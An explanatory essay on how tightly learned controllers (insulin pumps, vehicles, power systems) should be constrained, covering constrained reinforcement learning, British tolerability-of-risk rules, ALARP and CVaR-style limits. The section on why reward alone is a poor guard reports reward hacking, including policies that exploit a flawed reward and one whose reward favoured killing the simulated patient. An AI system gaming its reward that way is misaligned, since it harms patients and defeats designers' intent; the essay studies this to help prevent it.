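# How strict should safety constraints on learned controllers be in medicine, transport, energy and other high-stakes sectors?

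## What is a learned controller, and what does it mean to constrain one?

A learned controller is software that repeatedly decides what a machine or a treatment should do next, using a rule learned from data or practice rather than written by an engineer. It may set the dose of a drug, brake a car or open a valve in a chemical plant. Engineers usually produce the rule by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and shifts towards the actions that score well. Constraining a learned controller means limiting the harm it may do to achieve a high score. How tight the limit should be, and whether a hospital, a motorway and a power station need the same one, are questions of engineering, ethics and law.

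### An insulin-dosing policy

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to take it as a drug. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which causes chronic illness over the years, while too much causes low glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to coma or death. Many patients wear a sensor that reports their glucose every five minutes and a pump that delivers insulin, so a controller could in principle use the sensor's readings to set the pump's dose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes such a controller, trained on simulated patients.

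The *state* is the information the controller uses to make its next decision, here the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, 48 of each. This information is incomplete because the simulated body has 13 internal variables, the sensor is noisy, and the controller isn't told when the patient eats. The *action* is the size of the next dose, which the controller chooses every five minutes. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns a state into an action, in this case a neural network. The *reward* is a number the controller receives after each action. Fox and colleagues used the negative of a published risk score that rates low glucose as the more urgent danger. A reading of 70 mg/dL, the bottom of the healthy range, scores as badly as one of 280, which is 100 above the top.

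A dose acts for hours, so the next reading alone is a poor test of a policy. Reinforcement learning therefore uses the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with each reward's weight multiplied by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, for each step into the future. Fox and colleagues set γ at 0.99, which gives a reward eight hours away just under 40% of the weight of an immediate one. J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, averaged over the meals, sensor errors and other chance events that might occur.

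The algorithm searches for a policy with a high J(π) by trial and error. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with supervised learning, where a program learns from experts' examples; reinforcement learning suits tasks with an obvious goal but no obvious way to reach it. An untrained network chooses poor doses, so the algorithm records what followed each dose, adjusts the network to make doses with better consequences more likely, and repeats. Training this way on a real person would be reckless, so Fox and colleagues used a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, with 30 virtual patients. Each policy was trained for 300 rounds of 20 simulated days, or about 16 years on one patient. The trained policies achieved a median risk score of 6.50, against 8.86 for a conventional controller the team had tuned for each patient.

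The other source of experience is past records, such as logs of the doses that patients took and the glucose levels that followed. Learning from a log exposes nobody to new risk. Its weakness is limited coverage, as Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies*. A log contains little or nothing about doses that nobody took.

### Why reward alone is a poor guard

The return adds all rewards into one number, so a policy can score well despite causing harm in one place if it gains enough in another. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes this problem for insulin treatment. The usual aim is to minimise high glucose while ensuring that low glucose never occurs, but no treatment can rule out low glucose completely. A designer using a single reward must then decide how much reduction in high glucose offsets a given amount of low glucose, even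 though low glucose can have much more severe consequences.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an insulin policy on a reward that prioritised saving money on insulin, then scored it on the patient's health. It scored −599 thousand, against −72.6 thousand for an ordinary baseline policy and −43.4 thousand for one trained directly on health. The money-saving reward was not an absurd choice, since it correlated with the health score under the baseline policy, but the correlation broke down once the algorithm began to optimise. In one of their illustrations, a policy that tends to give only slightly less insulin at each step ends with glucose far outside the healthy range. A policy is said to be *reward hacking* when it does well on the reward its designers wrote but badly on the objective they intended.

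Better training does not fix a flawed reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed rewards in traffic, epidemic, insulin and video-game simulations and found that five led to policies with worse true results. More capable policies, such as those with larger networks, often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. The problem is still open. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains a policy against the worst true reward compatible with the written one. This helps, but the designer must first assume how closely the two are correlated.

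Some reward flaws are simpler and just as dangerous. In the set-up of Fox and colleagues, every reward was negative and a run ended early if glucose reached an extreme level. The shortest runs therefore scored highest, so the reward favoured killing the patient. To correct this, they added a penalty of 100,000 for ending a run this way. On a subset of six patients, the share of runs with a catastrophic failure (glucose below 5 mg/dL) fell from 4.2% to 0.2%.

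Rare harm is a separate problem because it hardly shows up in the data. One version of the controller produced 20 catastrophic failures in 9,000 ten-day runs, but none in the first portion of those tests, which covered more than 12 years of simulated treatment. Twelve years is roughly 450 runs, in which one would expect a single failure, and if failures are independent the chance of seeing none is about 37%. Choosing a policy by its average risk can also miss rare harm. When Fox and colleagues picked the version with the lowest average risk from all those saved during training, nearly a fifth of test runs ended in catastrophe. When they first discarded every version that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL in a trial period, only 0.07% of runs did. (The simulated patients never ate sugar to correct a low, as real ones do, so these rates probably overstate the danger.) That filter was a crude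 constraint, because a policy had to pass it however low its average risk.

### Adding a cost and a limit

One way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty from the controller's reward for each harmful event, but the right size for the penalty is hard to choose. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated agent a navigation task with side requirements, such as staying off forbidden ground 99% of the time, and tried seven penalty weights for each requirement. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations gave a policy that met both and still did the task well. With three, none of the 343 did. Penalties that were too small had no effect, and penalties that were too large distracted the agent from its task. A designer is more likely to know how much harm is acceptable than how much reward to subtract for each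 unit of harm.

The constrained Markov decision process, which the mathematician Eitan Altman introduced in 1999, lets the designer state that amount directly. In the notation of Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, simplified to a single kind of harm, the problem is:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

As before, π is the policy and J(π) its expected return. The *cost* c is a second number that the system records at every step alongside the reward, and it measures harm or rule-breaking. J_c(π) is the expected total cost under the policy, discounted and summed in the same way as the return. The *cost limit* d is the most that this total may be. "Subject to" means that any policy whose expected total cost exceeds d is ruled out, however high its return. The best policy is the one with the highest return among those that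 remain. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, which is one reason for including four hours of history in the state. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit.

For the insulin policy, let c equal 1 at every five-minute step with glucose below 54 mg/dL and 0 otherwise. Roy and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no cost like this turns the limit into a rate. With γ at 0.99, the discount weights add up to 100, so setting d = 1 allows the patient to spend 1% of discounted time below 54. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) already recommends a similar limit for patients: less than 1% of time below 54 mg/dL, about 14 minutes a day, and less than 4% below 70. For older adults, the limit on time below 70 drops to 1%. No training algorithm could have supplied these numbers, which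 an expert committee chose using clinical evidence and judgement.

The formula combines three decisions that different people may have to make. The first is what counts as harm, which fixes c. Reasonable people can disagree about this even for insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues treated the patient's health as the true aim and money as the flawed substitute, while Pan and colleagues did the reverse. They took the standpoint of a poorer patient who wants the cheapest treatment, and they counted it as a failure when larger networks reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia by giving extra insulin that cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. The second decision is how much harm to allow, which fixes d. The third is how to keep the policy within d, either through the training method or through a safety layer, a separate component that blocks unsafe doses while the policy runs. Getting one decision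 right does not make up for getting another wrong, since even a perfect safety layer can enforce the wrong limit.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and their weights. They are right, but the shift is worthwhile. A doctor or regulator can debate a limit on the minutes per day that glucose spends below 54 mg/dL and check it against a glucose record, which hardly anyone could do with a penalty weight.

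The mathematics takes d as given and doesn't specify how to choose it. Kushwaha and colleagues call it "a specified threshold". *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls it a "manually chosen threshold" that often needs much tuning. Roy and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers first ran an unconstrained policy to see what costs were typical, then picked their limits from that range. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) defends matching the limit to the difficulty of each task. In its experiments, imposing a single limit of 20 on all the simulated robots reduced returns on two of the tasks to near zero for every method, which made the comparison between methods useless. Gu, Yang and colleagues warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit of zero may ruin performance, while loose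 constraints may fail to secure safety.

These reasons are sound for a benchmark, which is meant to tell good algorithms from bad ones, but they do not help decide how much harm a patient or passenger should have to accept. A published result that a policy "satisfies its constraint" therefore means little in a hospital until somebody has justified the limit d. The constraint also applies to an average, so J_c(π) can stay below d while a few patients fare very badly. For this reason, designers sometimes limit the probability of harm, the harm in the worst cases, or the harm at every moment instead.

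### Safety while learning and safety in use

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez collect definitions of safe reinforcement learning, including a widely used one that requires a policy to respect constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Constraining a policy while it learns is quite different from constraining it only after deployment. If it learns in a simulator, even a mistake that kills the virtual patient harms no one, so only its behaviour after deployment matters. But a policy that learns by treating a real patient has to stay within the limit from the first dose, when it has had the least training.

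A controller that stays within a limit in the simulator where it learned may not do so elsewhere. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with eight constrained algorithms, each policy on a single virtual patient, and tested them on nine others. On the training patient, seven of the eight algorithms met the targets of more than 80% of time in the healthy range and a risk index below 5. On the new patients, all seven missed both targets, and time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth algorithm performed badly on every patient. Training on one patient is a harsh test, and a manufacturer would surely use more. But the result shows that whether J_c(π) ≤ d holds depends on the patient population as well as the policy.

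Kwon and colleagues tested *frozen* policies, which stop learning before release. A frozen policy still responds to every new reading, but the rule that maps readings to doses no longer changes. A policy that keeps learning in use can adjust that rule to the patient. This might close the gap they found, but they warn that it often takes a great deal of interaction and may break the limit along the way, and that retraining by trial and error on patients would be unethical. Continued learning also weakens the evidence from tests before release, because those tests cover only the version tested and not later ones.

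Fox and colleagues tried a compromise in simulation. They took a policy trained on one virtual patient, trained it on another for 50 rounds instead of 300, and then froze it for testing. Its median risk score was almost as good as that of a policy trained from scratch (6.83 against 6.50). It failed catastrophically about three times as often, in 0.22% of runs against 0.07%, but the exact ratio is unreliable because there were only about 20 failures against six.

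## Why should tolerable risk differ between sectors?

No controller that acts on people or machinery can be free of risk, so whoever sets the cost limit d has to decide how much harm to allow. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work and at major industrial sites, faced the same question over nuclear power. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) distinguishes accepting a risk from tolerating it. People *accept* a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it stands. They *tolerate* a risk when they live with it for some benefit, believing that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. Few people would simply accept the risk from a machine that doses patients or steers cars. Whether they tolerate it depends on how likely the harm is, what the harm is, who suffers it and what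 they get in return.

### What makes a risk harder to tolerate

Regulators treat irreversible harm more strictly than harm that can be undone, sometimes without good figures for its likelihood. If a heating controller lets an office go cold, the office can be reheated in an hour, but insulin cannot be removed from a patient once a pump has delivered it. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives the example of releasing genetically modified organisms, where the possible severity of the consequences dominates the decision because nobody can estimate their likelihood with much confidence.

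The number of people hurt at once matters, as well as the total. HSE tells its inspectors that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. A flaw in an insulin pump's learned policy could harm many people even though each pump can kill only its wearer, because a manufacturer may install the same policy in 100,000 pumps. HSE met a similar problem with nuclear reactors, and judged that the risk from the whole family of plants mattered as well as the risk from each one.

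Tolerable risk also depends on whether people consent to the risk and who benefits from it. HSE estimates that five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend carries a risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, yet people still choose to climb. The same people may object to a far smaller risk from a factory that somebody else decided to build. They have more reason to object if somebody else also gets the benefit. A dam endangers the people who live near it, while many of those who benefit live further away. Patients who wear an insulin pump bear the risk themselves and get better glucose control, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless taxi bears a risk from a journey that benefits someone else.

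People also tolerate more risk when someone can step in. Operators of a nuclear reactor have time to think, because reactors respond slowly to most signals and modern designs need no human action for the first half hour after a shutdown. A driver who has to take over from a faulty braking controller may have a second or two. A patient with an insulin pump can eat some sugar if she feels her glucose falling, but not if she is asleep.

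### Why the importance of a service cuts both ways

The more society depends on a service, the stronger the case for limiting its controller tightly, but the greater the harm of refusing a controller that would make the service more reliable. Electricity kills about one person in a million each year in Britain, but HSE points out that it saves many more by providing light and heat and by running lifts and life-support machines. A controller that blacks out a city removes these benefits, which is why power systems have reliability standards. For the same reason, refusing a controller that would have prevented a blackout does more harm than refusing one that would only save a factory some money.

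The harm done by refusing a learned controller depends on how much harm the current method does. In simulations by Fox and colleagues, learned insulin policies did better than a conventional controller. If those results carried over to real patients, a limit too strict for any learned policy to meet would leave patients with the worse treatment. On the roads, the comparison is with human drivers, and more than 5,000 people a year were dying in British traffic when HSE wrote its nuclear document.

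British safety law only partly accounts for this. HSE says that a railway operator planning to raise its fares need not consider whether some passengers will switch to cars and die on the roads, because the operator does not control that choice. Weighing such effects is the Government's job. On the same reasoning, the maker of a learned controller is responsible for deaths the controller causes but not for those that occur under the present system while its launch is delayed. A regulator who looks only at the maker's duties will therefore tend to set limits that are too strict in sectors where the present system does a lot of harm. The importance of a service is a good reason to spend more on developing and testing its controllers, but it doesn't by itself show that d should be lower.

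### What people accept, and what they say they would accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use society's behaviour to measure its tolerance of risk. He argued that society had balanced benefit and risk by trial, error and correction, so national accident records should reveal what it found acceptable. He plotted his estimates of the risk of accidental death against the money value of the benefit for a range of voluntary and involuntary activities. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list his three main results. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk rose roughly with the third power of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be eight times as dangerous. The risk of dying from disease seemed to serve as a benchmark for other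 risks.

Otway and Cohen then reanalysed Starr's own data and found that his precise results did not hold up. Starr had based the third-power rule partly on miners' pay, which rose with the danger of the work. Because miners would earn something even in a safe job, Otway and Cohen subtracted a basic wage of $2 an hour, and found that the extra pay rose in proportion to the risk. For voluntary activities in general, the best fit was a power of 1.8. For involuntary ones it was about six, but this was based on only three data points, for motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power. (Starr had plotted a fourth, natural hazards, but had no benefit to assign to it.) The benefit values were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, while another reasonable method gave about $100. The refitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks crossed, so there was no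 fixed ratio between them, such as Starr's 1,000.

Otway and Cohen accepted that choice and personal control matter, and Starr had hedged his results. A more basic problem than the curve-fitting is that accident records show which risks people took, but not what they knew about those risks or whether they had any alternative.

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly. In 1978 they had 76 people, recruited through the League of Women Voters in Oregon, judge 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. The participants thought most of the current risks were too high, and the risks they perceived had little relation to the benefits. But they said they would accept more risk where the benefit was greater, as Starr had proposed. They also rated each item on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and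 whether it kills many at once. The researchers reduced these qualities to two dimensions, *dread*, which covers risks that are catastrophic, probably fatal and instinctively frightening, and *unknown risk*, which covers risks that are new, delayed in their effects or poorly understood.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey online with 83 Americans, eight of whom they excluded. The ranking of the risks had hardly changed in almost 40 years, though dread now counted for more. On average, participants wanted motor vehicles to be five to eight times safer, surgery about three times safer and nuclear power more than twice as safe. They thought electric power was nearly safe enough, and that commercial aviation could be somewhat riskier than it is.

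People therefore want levels of risk to differ, but not in the way they do now. These answers are a poor basis for a cost limit, though, because participants agreed only weakly about how much safer each item should be, and some averages are strange. On average, they wanted skiing, a highly voluntary risk, to be seven to twelve times safer.

### Three principles for setting a level

One way for a regulator to set a number for tolerable risk is to fix a ceiling on the risk anyone should have to bear, whatever the benefit to others. HSE calls this an equity-based criterion because it starts from the idea that everyone has a right to some minimum of protection. A ceiling protects the few people who face a high risk even when the average is low. However, regulators often apply it to unrealistic worst cases, and the protection then costs far more than it is worth.

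Another rule, which French railway engineers call GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall"), requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable system already in service. A new signalling system may therefore be less safe in one respect if it is safer in others by enough to compensate. The rule doesn't require a theory of what risk is tolerable, and it takes account of the harm done by present practice. But it also carries over any flaws in present practice, and it can't be applied when no comparable system exists.

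A regulator can also require a safety measure whenever the harm it prevents is worth more than the measure costs. This rule directs money to where it does the most good. But it sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person, so it would leave someone in great danger if protecting them were expensive enough.

These rules can contradict each other. A controller that exposes bystanders to a 1 in 20,000 annual risk of death meets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, but it fails GAMAB if the system it replaces exposes them to a risk of only 1 in 50,000. A controller with a risk of 1 in 8,000 exceeds the ceiling, yet using it in place of a system with a risk of 1 in 5,000 would save lives.

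### The British framework

HSE combines a ceiling with a weighing of costs, and adds a general policy that standards should improve or at least not slip, which comes close to GAMAB. It draws the framework as a triangle, with risk rising from bottom to top through three regions. In the *unacceptable* region at the top, HSE rules an activity out whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. In the *tolerable* region, people put up with a risk for the benefits it brings, provided those responsible assess it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically. Risks in the *broadly acceptable* region at the bottom are comparable to those people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE usually asks for further action only if a reasonably practicable measure is available.

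| Risk of death per year | What HSE uses it for | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Ceiling for workers | About the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepts |
| 1 in 10,000 | Ceiling for members of the public near any large industrial plant | Ten times stricter than for workers; equal to the average risk of dying in traffic at the time |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for members of the public near a new nuclear power station | A public inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point |
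| 1 in 1 million | Boundary of the broadly acceptable region, for workers and public alike | About the risk of electrocution at home |

HSE based most of these figures on risks that people already ran, much as Starr had tried to do, and describes them as guidelines to interpret with common sense. The figures cover only deaths, so they do not directly apply to a week of poor glucose control or a town without power.

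HSE set the nuclear figure ten times tighter than the general one for reasons more practical than public dread of radiation. Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, had proposed 1 in 100,000 as the limit of acceptable risk to the public. HSE declined to impose that limit on every industry, but adopted it for new nuclear stations because they could broadly achieve it and measure it. A sector can therefore face a stricter standard because its engineers are able to meet it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now regulates British nuclear sites, still works this way and places the tolerability of risk "at the heart of" its framework.

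The ceilings on tolerable risk explain little of the difference between sectors because, as HSE admits, they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the risk of death at work was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services. The risk in construction was 18 times as high, yet both were far below the ceiling of 1 in 1,000. Public concern can matter more than these numbers. Gas in the home killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, a risk within the broadly acceptable region, but HSE stepped up enforcement because some of the deaths occurred where landlords had skipped cheap safety checks.

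HSE has a separate figure for accidents that kill many people at once. An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more is intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. This figure too came from a precedent, a cluster of chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where major accidents are possible, covers accidents of other sizes. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) describes how the permitted frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, so an accident that kills 500 may happen no more than once in 50,000 years. Both limits average one death a century, so large accidents get no extra weight at this stage. Inspectors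 add that weight later, when they judge how much a company should spend on safety.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Most industrial risks fall in the tolerable region, where the main requirement is to make them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The meaning of this phrase comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have made the roof and sides of an underground road secure. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may omit a measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

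Suppose the same duty applied to insulin pumps, and that an extra sensor in each of 10,000 pumps would cut every wearer's annual risk of death by 1 in 100,000. That would prevent an average of one death every ten years. HSE's benchmark for preventing a death was about £1 million in 2001, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the worth of anyone's life. The sensors would therefore be worth £100,000 a year, or £10 a wearer each year. If costs and benefits were weighed equally, the maker would have to fit them at any annual cost up to £10 a wearer. Under ALARP, the maker would also have to fit them at higher costs, such as £11, until the cost became grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

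HSE has no formula for how far a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit before a company can reject it. That is a matter of judgement, but HSE believes the multiple should rise with the risk. It does not take into account the company's ability to pay. It does consider the age of the plant, because a measure that is practicable in a new plant may cost too much to retrofit in an old one. New equipment, as learned controllers will often be, therefore generally faces a higher standard than the equipment it replaces.

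The constrained Markov decision process also falls short of ALARP because it includes no incentive to reduce the expected cost further below d. A good algorithm will use up the whole allowance of harm if doing so earns even a little more reward. A designer who took ALARP seriously would treat d as a starting point, lower it step by step, measure how much performance each step lost, and stop only when the next step would sacrifice far more than it saved.

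### Does uneven strictness cost lives?

Money spent on reducing a small risk can't be spent on reducing a larger one. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared the cost of 587 ways of saving lives in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention, and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. At those medians, $10 million buys about 530 years of life in medicine and fewer than four in the control of toxic substances. Society could save more lives for the same total spending by moving money from the expensive measures to the cheaper ones.

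The comparison doesn't depend on what a life is worth, which economists have struggled to agree on. Graham and Vaupel (1981) cite nine studies that estimated the value of a life from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, and the estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.5 million. The imbalance could arise because people struggle to distinguish small risks. According to *Risk Within Reason* (1990), by the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi, people find it very difficult to tell a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, although the second is 100 times as large.

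A practical answer to Tengs and colleagues is that nobody holds the combined budget. When HSE considers a safety investment on the railways, it may not ask whether the money would do more good in the National Health Service. Relaxing the rules for a chemical company would mostly enrich the company. These obstacles make it harder to gain from moving money between sectors, but they do not justify the imbalance.

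A more principled answer is that people care about more than the statistical size of a risk, as *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 1993) argues. Counting only life-years treats a death among people who chose a risk for their own benefit the same as a death among people who had no say and gained nothing. It would be odd to tell the neighbours of a chemical plant that their protection was poor value because the same money could extend the lives of strangers. The case for different standards seems sound to me when it rests on consent and fair distribution.

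Dread is a weaker reason for tolerable risk to differ. HSE has made some allowance for it by valuing the prevention of a cancer death at twice the usual figure, though it planned research to check whether that was right. Public concern can also lead regulators to set the risk figures aside. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure activity centres, even though the record showed a low risk of death. It normally reserves licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. HSE defends taking such concerns seriously because an accident that destroys trust in regulators does further harm. It also warns that rules made to satisfy a passing alarm have serious drawbacks.

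Learned controllers are new, and few of the people exposed to them know how they work, so the surveys suggest that people will demand a tighter limit on them than on a conventional controller with the same accident record. Some extra strictness is reasonable while there is little evidence about their safety, because an unfamiliar system may fail in ways that nobody has thought of. Once the evidence is good, extra strictness based only on unfamiliarity can keep a safer controller out of use and harm the people who would have benefited from it.

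### When engineers misapply the figures

A well-chosen figure for tolerable risk does little good if engineers misuse it, and Stanley and colleagues, who are safety consultants, find that companies often do. Their main example is layer of protection analysis, in which engineers take one accident scenario, count the safeguards against it and work out how reliable any additional safety system must be (its integrity level).

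A ceiling on individual risk covers all the hazards a person faces, but it is often mistakenly applied to a single scenario. If a worker is exposed to 20 scenarios and the company allows each a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the worker's total risk could reach 1 in 50 a year. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies, which doesn't depend on how many others are present. If the tolerable limit for one person is 1 in 100,000, tightening it to 1 in a million because ten people are present would be the opposite mistake. The number of victims belongs in a separate calculation of *societal risk*, which Stanley and colleagues consider the more relevant measure for most major accidents.

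An error can leave a process with too little protection or make a company buy an expensive safety system it doesn't need. The same confusion can arise with a learned controller, because it is usually only one of several hazards on a site. If a company allows the controller the full 1 in 1,000 risk of death, it leaves no room for falls, fires or anything else that might kill its workers.

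## What form should a constraint take for each kind of harm?

A figure for tolerable risk sets how much harm is acceptable, but a designer still has to decide how that harm may be spread. One death a year for a thousand years has the same average as a thousand deaths in one of those years and none in the others. The constraint J_c(π) ≤ d allows both equally because it limits only expected cost.

Researchers also write limits in other ways. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, lists seven, which reduce to three basic forms. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a fourth. In the table, C is the total cost of one *episode*, which is one complete run of a task, such as a day's treatment or a car journey. E is the average over episodes, and P is probability.

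| Form | Formula | Plain meaning | Harm it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | The average cost is at most d | Frequent, small and reversible |
| Chance constraint | P(C > d) ≤ δ | The cost exceeds d in at most a fraction δ of episodes | Rare but bounded |
| Limit on CVaR | CVaR_ε(C) ≤ d | The average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes is at most d | Rare and possibly very large |
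| Hard constraint | P(C > 0) = 0 | No episode has any cost | Never acceptable |

To calculate CVaR from a test, sort the episodes by cost and average the most expensive ones. With 10,000 episodes and ε = 0.1%, that means the worst ten. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, give the general formula:

CVaR_ε(C) = (1/ε) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − ε to 1

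Here q(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed.

The four forms differ only if the designer allows some harm. *Safety-Biased Policy Optimisation* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) points out that costs are never negative, so an average of zero requires a cost of zero in practically every episode. A limit of zero on expected cost is therefore a hard constraint, and so is a limit of zero on CVaR.

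### Policies with the same average cost

Suppose policy A has a cost of 1 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 1,000 in one episode in 1,000 and no cost in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1, so a limit of 1 on expected cost allows both. But if a cost of 1 represents a few minutes of mildly low glucose and a cost of 1,000 represents a coma, most patients would probably prefer policy A.

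A chance constraint can distinguish policy A from policy B. Suppose the cost may exceed 10 in at most one episode in 10,000. Policy A meets this limit because its cost never exceeds 10, but policy B exceeds 10 in one episode in 1,000. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of a chosen fraction of the worst episodes, also distinguishes them. For the worst 0.1% of episodes, it is 1 under A and 1,000 under B.

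Policy C costs 20,000 in one episode in 20,000 and nothing otherwise. Its expected cost is also 1, and it easily meets the chance constraint, although its bad episode is 20 times as bad as B's. A chance constraint limits how often the cost exceeds a threshold, but not by how much. CVaR does distinguish A from C.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
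| Episodes costing more than 10 | None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| CVaR over the worst 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with any cost | All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Policies B and C are as bad in the tail as their average permits. Keswani and colleagues show that, estimation error aside, a limit of d on expected cost guarantees only that CVaR is at most d/ε, which here is 1 divided by 0.001. (They also describe CVaR as the average of all costs at or above a cutoff. That works for costs that vary continuously, but B's cutoff is zero, so the average would include every episode and come out at 1.)

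A hard constraint would rule out all three policies, and policy A, the mildest, would violate it in every episode. Such a constraint makes sense only if the cost function counts intolerable harm and nothing else. A designer who wants a hard constraint therefore has to give minor and grave harms separate cost functions, each with its own limit.

### Matching the form to the harm

A limit on expected cost suits harms that accumulate without danger, such as wear on a valve, where the maintenance bill depends on the total. Kanwar and colleagues also recommend it for resources, and give the example of a drone that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. This example is doubtful, because a drone that uses a full battery on average may run out on something like half its flights. Wachi and colleagues list a form that fits better, which requires the total cost of each episode to stay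 within a positive allowance with probability 1. This is still a hard constraint, but it applies to the total, so the drone can use energy as long as it never exceeds the allowance.

When a constraint limits only an average, low penalties at other times can offset the penalty for entering an unsafe region, as Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) note in *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) observe in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a policy may even break a safety rule in every episode, provided the total penalty stays small enough.

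Expected cost is popular anyway, largely for mathematical convenience that has nothing to do with the harm. It has the same mathematical structure as the return, so an algorithm can add the two and optimise the sum. Chen and colleagues suspect that researchers avoided probabilities because they had no ready formula for how a small change to the policy would alter a probability.

A chance constraint suits harms that are rare and roughly equal in size, such as a tank overflowing into a basin that can hold its whole contents. The designer has to state the period it covers. An insulin controller makes 288 decisions a day. If each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing dangerously low glucose, the patient would face a risk of about 3% a day and 58% a month. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the constraint to the whole episode:

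P(the state is safe at every step) ≥ 1 − δ

Wang and colleagues go further and require a minimum probability of safety from every permitted starting state. This matters for fairness because an average over starting states would let a policy endanger a few frail patients as long as it treated the robust majority well. HSE's ceiling on individual risk is meant to prevent the same problem.

A designer whose software handles only expected costs can still enforce a chance constraint by keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed that number, so it stays below δ too. But this makes the policy more cautious than necessary. If each spell of low glucose lasts an hour, it counts as 12 unsafe steps, and the policy has to make such spells 12 times rarer than the chance constraint requires. Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy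 under the chance constraint itself earns at least as much reward as the best one under this substitute.

CVaR suits harms with no natural maximum, such as blackouts, which may affect a street or a country. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* describes the same pattern in simulated robots. A robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit another soon, so a few episodes do far more harm than the rest, which makes the distribution *heavy-tailed*. In the paper's experiments, a standard method that learned to estimate harm from simulated human preferences underestimated the heavy tail. On a navigation task with a harm limit of 20, the resulting policy appeared to meet the limit, but its true average was 27.

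CVaR's weakness is that it needs a lot of evidence. The error bound that Keswani and colleagues derive is proportional to 1/√ε, so it is ten times as large for the worst 0.1% of episodes as for the worst 10%. No formula can reveal a disaster that never occurred in testing. If engineers tested policy C for 10,000 episodes, they would have a 61% chance of seeing no disaster, in which case they would estimate its CVaR as zero.

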